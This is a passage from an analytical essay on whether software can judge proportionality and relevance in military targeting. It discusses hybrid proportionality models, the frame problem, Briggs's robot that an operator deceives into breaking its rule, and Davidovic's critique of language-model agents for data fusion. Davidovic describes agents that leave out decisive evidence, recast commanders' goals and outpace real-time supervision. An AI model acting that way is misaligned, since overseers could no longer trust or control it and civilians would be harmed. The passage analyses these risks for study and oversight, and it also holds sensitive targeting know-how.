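Later versions simplify the inputs but keep the same basic limits. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) combines fuzzy rules with a neural network. The model's yes-or-no version was 64 per cent accurate when collateral damage included psychological harm and 72 per cent accurate when it did not.

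*System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) uses expert rules to give a verdict on each of 54 combinations of civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage, which each have three levels, and damage to civilian objects, which is a yes or a no. Under these rules, 34 combinations are proportional when only physical harm counts, and 30 when psychological harm counts too. Sensors cannot settle the four verdicts that change, because they depend on what counts as harm. The 2020 study had suggested leaving psychological harm out of a strictly legal version.

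A program that always answered "proportional" would be right for 63 per cent of the table's rows when only physical harm is counted, and 56 per cent when psychological harm is included. If the 2025 examples had a similar balance, the trained model was only eight or nine percentage points more accurate than such a program.

The 2026 simulation draws the military advantage at random from set probabilities, so it does not model the estimate that commanders find hardest to formalise. The paper also states that a higher advantage pushes the verdict towards "disproportional", which is the reverse of the law and may be a slip in the wording.

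*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which a human operator and an AI agent jointly assess the proportionality of a strike on an air-defence network in a coastal city where soldiers and civilians share infrastructure. The model's value for military advantage depends partly on authority within the team, and in the simulation it falls below zero while collateral damage stays high. A commander would expect the advantage of destroying an air-defence network to depend on the enemy and the plan. A constraint that used only the number would not detect this difference in meaning.

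### Who has to judge

The ICRC holds that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must also judge whether the results are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. The ICRC's paper covers autonomous weapons, not advisory software such as the 2020 model. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, and so cannot estimate harm and advantage for a particular strike.

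The user therefore has to judge every possible strike before activating the weapon, which the ICRC considers especially hard in cities. It recommends using these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and limiting the number of strikes, the area and the duration. If no civilians or civilian objects are at risk, even indirectly, expected civilian harm is zero, so it cannot be excessive and the user does not have to weigh it against the expected military advantage.

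Some states read the law less strictly. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom hold that people can exercise their judgement well before the weapon engages a target, as long as the technology and circumstances allow it, the decision reflects human agency and people remain accountable. A few states and experts see no general legal obstacle to programming a weapon to compute elements of advantage and incidental loss. They add that software could help commanders find gaps in their information about a target. On this view, a machine could apply limits that a commander had set beforehand, such as the three in the pickup scene.

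Both positions let machines calculate, hold people responsible, and accept that the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance. They differ over how much may change between the judgement and the strike. Other participants at the 2022 workshop in Stockholm insisted that people must judge reasonably close in time to the attack for the judgement to stay valid. Bruun and colleagues write that proponents of the opposing view still have to explain how far ahead a commander may assess advantage and excessiveness. Several participants also pointed out that users would have to be willing to put numbers on the values they give to different factors.

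An upper limit on harm alone would avoid some of these problems, because the software would not have to estimate advantage. A commander could set it for one operation and give it an expiry time:

`refuse if expected_harm > ceiling or time > ceiling_expiry or plan has changed`

A person would still have to judge whether any remaining attack was proportionate, and someone would have to enter any change of plan. If the ceiling of 2 ran until 15:00 and nobody had recorded that the soldiers had left, the software would allow the 14:20 strike.

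## Is the gap missing data, or something no representation can supply?

The software that allowed the 14:20 strike lacked one fact, that the soldiers had left the base. People explain such gaps in two ways. On the missing-data view, the fact exists and an army can get it with more sensors, links between databases and a vocabulary that has a field for it. On the relevance view, these improvements help but can't close the gap, because no designer can list in advance the kinds of fact that will matter in a scene.

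The relevance view is easy to overstate, because few facts are beyond representation altogether. Once somebody has pointed out a fact, a programmer can add a field for it. But the field has to exist before the weapon reaches the compound, and people often learn which field they needed only from the scene itself. Lawyers have a similar worry about lists of examples. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* gives examples of civilians who do and don't take part in the fighting, then warns that examples "cannot replace a careful assessment of the concrete circumstances".

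### What an action leaves unchanged

Philosophers discuss the relevance view under the name of the frame problem, which began as a narrower puzzle in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. Suppose a program holds a list of facts about the compound and a rule for what happens when someone carries in a tube:

`after carry_in(man_3, tube_1): inside(tube_1, compound)`

The rule gives only the new position of the tube, so the program cannot conclude that the pickup is still parked outside or that building_9 is still a clinic. A person would assume both. In logic, somebody has to write a statement for every kind of fact that each kind of action leaves unchanged. With 50 kinds of action and 100 kinds of fact, that could mean nearly 5,000 statements, almost all of them trivial.

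Logicians have largely solved this version. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write one rule for each kind of fact, listing only the actions that change it:

`is_clinic(b) after action a if and only if a opens a clinic in b, or b was a clinic before a and a does not close it`

A hundred such rules replace the 5,000 statements. They work if the list of relevant actions is complete and somebody reports each action when it happens. Otherwise the program keeps the old fact and treats it as certain. Something similar happened to the entry for the school at Minab, which stayed "military" because no report of a change to the building reached the database. That failure fits the missing-data view well, since the program lacked a report of an event it could easily have represented.

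### Judging what is relevant

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the frame problem its wider sense in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It knows that the bomb is on the same wagon as the battery, but it pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. The second tries to deduce every consequence of pulling the wagon, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving that this won't change the colour of the walls. The third has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it sits outside the room identifying thousands of consequences to ignore. Each robot could have reasoned about the bomb if something had directed its attention to the bomb in time.

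Suppose the drone's video in the pickup scene also shows a dark wet patch on the road between the clinic and the compound. An analyst who notices it may think of a burst water main, and then the four men with a long tube look much more like plumbers. The camera recorded the patch, so the data are not missing. The system lacks any connection between damp ground and whether a man is a fighter.

A designer who thinks the gap is missing data can add a class, `wet_ground`, that would raise the probability of a pipe repair. But a wet patch is not evidence of a leak if it rained that morning, so the rule also needs the weather, and it needs to exclude the case where a mortar crew has stopped beside someone else's leak. In another case the decisive clue might be a funeral notice or a power cut. Checking every combination of facts does not solve the problem either. A record with 1,000 facts has 499,500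 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the clue here depends on at least three facts together (the patch, the dry weather and the tube).

Many analysts would miss the patch, which is consistent with the relevance view. But people can notice it without being told beforehand that it might matter, and the dispute is about whether software can do the same.

### Civilians' minds and targeting categories

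The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello make a related argument in a 2012 chapter of *Robot Ethics* about moving military robots from battlefields without civilians to places where soldiers and civilians mix. Where there are no civilians, a robot may assume that everyone it meets is a combatant. In a town it has to work out who is one, and this often requires attributing intentions. People read intentions partly through emotion. A man who sprints from the compound gate may be frightened for a child or about to attack, and an observer who has felt that kind of fear has some basis for telling the difference. Guarini and Bello argue that a system without emotions cannot use its own states to predict other people's emotions or actions.

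The argument is weakest where it moves from "cannot use its own emotions" to "cannot predict emotions". Software without emotions might still learn from many recorded scenes how frightened people move, and testers could use actors to measure whether it does so well enough. This reply does not answer the first half of the argument, since distinguishing combatants from civilians in a town often depends on their intentions, which sensors do not record.

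The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that targeting systems help to create the categories they are supposed to detect. The compound shows how this could happen. Suppose staff profile a fighter as an adult man who arrives in a group, carries something long and stays away from the main road. The profile fits 100 men, of whom 40 are fighters, and strikes kill all 100. If staff record each dead man as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, and nobody visits the sites, the record will show 100 correct identifications out of 100. A program trained on this record will treat the habits of the other 60 men as further signs of a fighter.

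Investigators could break this loop by identifying the dead independently, and the record would then show 40 out of 100. The argument is also much weaker for objects such as anti-ship missiles, whose nature doesn't depend on the observer. It is strongest for people whose status staff infer from patterns of behaviour. In those cases, better sensors alone would make things worse, since they would find more men who fit the profile. Independent investigation supplies data, so the missing-data view can accommodate that part of the criticism. But people, not sensors, decide to sort a district's residents into "suspect" and "neutral" in the first place. The subtitle of Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) refers to expanding the frame of human control from military operations to democratic governance, and choices of this kind seem to belong in that wider frame.

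### Following many rules at once

Besides judging which facts are relevant, somebody has to judge which rules apply to them. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) identifies three difficulties a machine would face in following the law of war. Schieman teaches at the US Military Academy and is sympathetic to Arkin's aim of weapons that break the law less often than soldiers do.

Rules differ in how specific they are and in whether they permit, require or forbid. An instruction to a computer, such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right", leaves nothing to interpret. "Treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Many laws fall between these extremes, and whoever or whatever follows the rules has to handle all these kinds together.

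Lawyers write rules in ordinary language, whose words vary in meaning between communities. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. This rule can be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing, depending on what the reader considers reasonable. Schieman compares this with telling a child not to hit people. The parent means something closer to not hitting people "unless they are physically harming you", and finds the full list of exceptions hard to write down.

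Applying a rule can require reasoning about other rules, past cases and changing interpretations all at once. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers generally read the article as a ban on wartime assassination, and the US Army's field manual adopted that reading in 1956, but nobody could work it out from the word alone. Rules can also pull against each other, and several can apply to a single vehicle. During counter-insurgency operations, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that appeared to be collecting the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Schieman treats this as legally defensible but in tension with the purpose of the medical emblem. The legal defence looks doubtful, since wounded people are protected whether or not their vehicle carries an emblem.

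These difficulties don't all support the relevance view. Engineers can handle different kinds of rules with separate mechanisms for prohibitions, permissions and obligations, as Arkin's prototype did for two of the three. Commanders can define "reasonable" for one operation in the rules of engagement, though another army may define it differently. Reasoning over everything at once is the frame problem again, applied to legal rules instead of facts about the scene.

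Schieman considers an objection that would avoid all three. Commanders might want only machines that act in accordance with the law, whether or not the machines represent any rule, and a network trained on lawful decisions could do that. He admits some sympathy for the idea and says that if such machines could be built, all sides might be better off. But he worries that the network would learn something close to the ban on attacking civilians, perhaps "don't attack civilians, other things being equal", and that nobody could find the difference because the network is opaque. He adds that such systems handle cases between their training examples far better than cases beyond them, though this is a claim about the technology of the time, and he expected surprises from larger models. The worry about hidden exceptions supports a separate, readable constraint more than it counts against machines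 in general, because a written veto on attacking recorded civilians contains only the exceptions its author wrote.

### The standard of human performance

Soldiers also act on incomplete information. The ICRC (2006) wrote of fighters who are "farmers by day and fighters by night", and of armed forces that cannot properly identify their adversary and are therefore more likely to attack civilians by mistake. Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, therefore takes the conduct of human soldiers as the standard, and asks whether robots can comply with the law as well as soldiers do without replicating their full moral faculties. In its discussion of the ethical governor, *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concedes that robots might at some point be statistically better soldiers, but asks how anyone could ensure that they classify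 people correctly.

The reply defeats any argument that software must judge relevance perfectly. At Minab, lawyers, analysts and commanders all missed the school's website. But a fair comparison would test soldiers and software on the same scenes, and none of the tests described earlier did that for distinction.

An average could also hide a difference in how errors are distributed. Suppose soldiers misjudge 2 compounds in every 100, spread evenly over 100 villages of equal size. The software misjudges only 1 in 100, but all its errors fall in the one village where people are laying water pipes, and there it is wrong every time. The software has the better average, but the people in that village are far worse off with it. Commanders could withdraw it from the village once they understood the pattern, but they might learn the pattern only from the first few strikes. On the relevance view,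 we should expect concentrated errors like these from software that relies on a fixed list, because a clue missing from the list is missing from every judgment the software makes. Soldiers share blind spots too, especially when they have the same training, so the difference is a matter of degree.

### Enough knowledge to refuse

Forbidding an attack takes less information than permitting one, so a veto may not require a soldier's understanding of the scene. Minimally just AI relies on this by checking only for a few signs, such as a red cross.

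Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, tests this idea with a thought experiment in which the ethics are trivial. A robot in a room of soda-can towers has one rule, which is never to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else.

1. The operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, and it refuses. He then steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight. It has no rule connecting "go straight" with the tower's collapse, so it drives through.
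2. The programmer adds that rule. The operator says the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot believes him.
3. The next version trusts its own sensors. The operator says the owner has given him the tower, and the robot believes that.
4. The last version stops believing an operator who has given one forbidden order. Nobody can trick it, but an honest user who forgot which tower was which can't correct the mistake, and the robot becomes useless to him.

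The rule was perfect throughout. Each failure came from the inputs, and the same failures could occur at the compound. A weapon programmed not to strike a clinic might accept an order to strike a generator behind the compound wall, because nobody recorded that the generator powers the clinic's refrigerators. An operator in a hurry might wrongly record that the clinic has closed. If the weapon rejected every such entry, it would block attacks that commanders have good reason to make, and commanders would stop using it.

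Briggs notes that Arkin's design lets an identified person override the governor, which would also free a robot paralysed by its own inferences. With the override, a person again judges what is relevant, but in the soda-can room that person is the deceiver.

The reply therefore works for a limited purpose. On either view, a veto on attacking a marked hospital can prevent some wrongful strikes, provided that the software can detect the mark and that the order refers to the hospital or to something whose effects on it the software can compute. The views differ about the remaining wrongful strikes. If the data are merely missing, adding vetoes will keep catching more of them, but if relevance is open-ended, each new veto will catch fewer than the last, and many of the remaining strikes will be wrongful because of something nobody thought to list.

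### Agents that interpret plain language

Language-model agents seem to offer a way to avoid fixed lists altogether. In such an agent, a language model plans the steps towards a goal, calls other software to carry them out, examines the results and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal. Davidovic (2026), a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, explains in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* why these agents suit data fusion. She mainly criticises their use in the paper, so her account of their advantages is not promotional.

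In older systems, she writes, programmers had to anticipate the goals. A system could raise an alert when something crossed a perimeter because someone had coded that condition, but a commander couldn't add the goal of finding a hostage halfway through an operation. With an agent, he can say that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and ask which. The agent might connect a little blue cloth that three cameras happened to record with the hostage's clothes, even though no one had created a data field for blue cloth.

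She attributes the advantage to four features, each of which also carries a cost.

| Feature | What it offers fusion | Where Davidovic sees the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Sends another sensor when the evidence is weak | The agent decides when evidence suffices and when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | Combines raw feeds, transcripts and notes without a fixed format | Users can't see how it read the data or the rules |
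| Goal orientation | Breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them | It recasts what the commander meant |
| Dynamic memory | Uses past events to judge new ones | Scenes that look alike to an observer may get different treatment |

For example, a drone feed shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number. An older system might average the counts or discard one, while an agent could treat the disagreement as informative. At the compound, it might link the wet road to last week's report of a burst water main and direct the second drone to look for a toolbag.

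These examples illustrate what agents could do, but Davidovic reports no experiment and says it is unclear how far such uses have got in practice. She finds no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management software of the defence company Anduril, has a language model at its core. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 does include agents for battle management, and a Pentagon unit then offered 100 million dollars in prizes for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. It is plausible that a language model could pick out an unlisted clue, but the tests described earlier don't show this, because they did not score descriptions of real scenes. An agent could also see significance where there is none, for example by connecting the same wet patch with men washing out a mortar pit.

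Davidovic's main objection would hold even if the agents were accurate. She argues that data fusion largely determines which target an army strikes, so when an agent does the fusing, human judgement is no longer part of the explanation for the strike, even if a person approves the target at the end. She compares the agent to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the accused was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the accused's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but it is wrongful because of what the officer left out. Davidovic also doubts that people could supervise the agents in real time, because anything fast enough to follow them would itself have to interpret data.

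The comparison is a good one, but the officer in it is human. Commanders already depend on analysts who choose what to report, and at Minab the people who approved the target were also far from the facts. Unlike the officer, an agent can't be questioned by investigators, and its reasons for leaving something out may not be recoverable. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents for fusion and battle management in lethal settings under current and foreseeable conditions. She considers a ban unrealistic and proposes measures including tougher testing and keeping parts of the control software free of interpretation by language models.

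A weapon constraint would be such a part, but it would be an independent check only if certain entries, such as registered hospitals and the attacker's own message log, reached it by a route the agent couldn't alter. A fixed vocabulary works best for these entries, so the agent would add most on the other entries, where the constraint would be least able to check its work.

### Observations that would favour either view

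Investigations after mistaken strikes are poor evidence for choosing between the views. With hindsight, investigators can always name the decisive fact and recommend a data field for it, so every accident looks like a case of missing data. A fairer test would freeze the vocabulary first, then apply it to new scenes.

Suppose testers collect 200 scenes, staged or real, and experienced analysts agree on the one kind of fact that decides each. The testers count how many kinds occur only once. A statistical estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next scene will turn on a kind nobody has yet seen:

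`chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / scenes examined`

If 60 kinds occurred once, a vocabulary built from those scenes would lack what matters in about 30 per cent of new scenes. If only 4 did, the figure would be 2 per cent. On the missing-data view, this figure should fall towards zero as the collection grows, while on the relevance view it should level off well above zero. The estimate assumes that new scenes resemble the old ones, so testers would have to repeat it in another district and against opponents who know what the vocabulary contains.

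Agents need a different test because they have no fixed vocabulary to freeze. Testers could take scenes whose decisive clue no designer had listed and make a copy of each with the clue removed. A competent agent would change its assessment when the clue was present but not when it was absent. If agents did this as often as experienced analysts, that would show that software can judge relevance without a list. If they missed most of the clues, or found equally convincing ones in the copies, the relevance view would hold for agents too.
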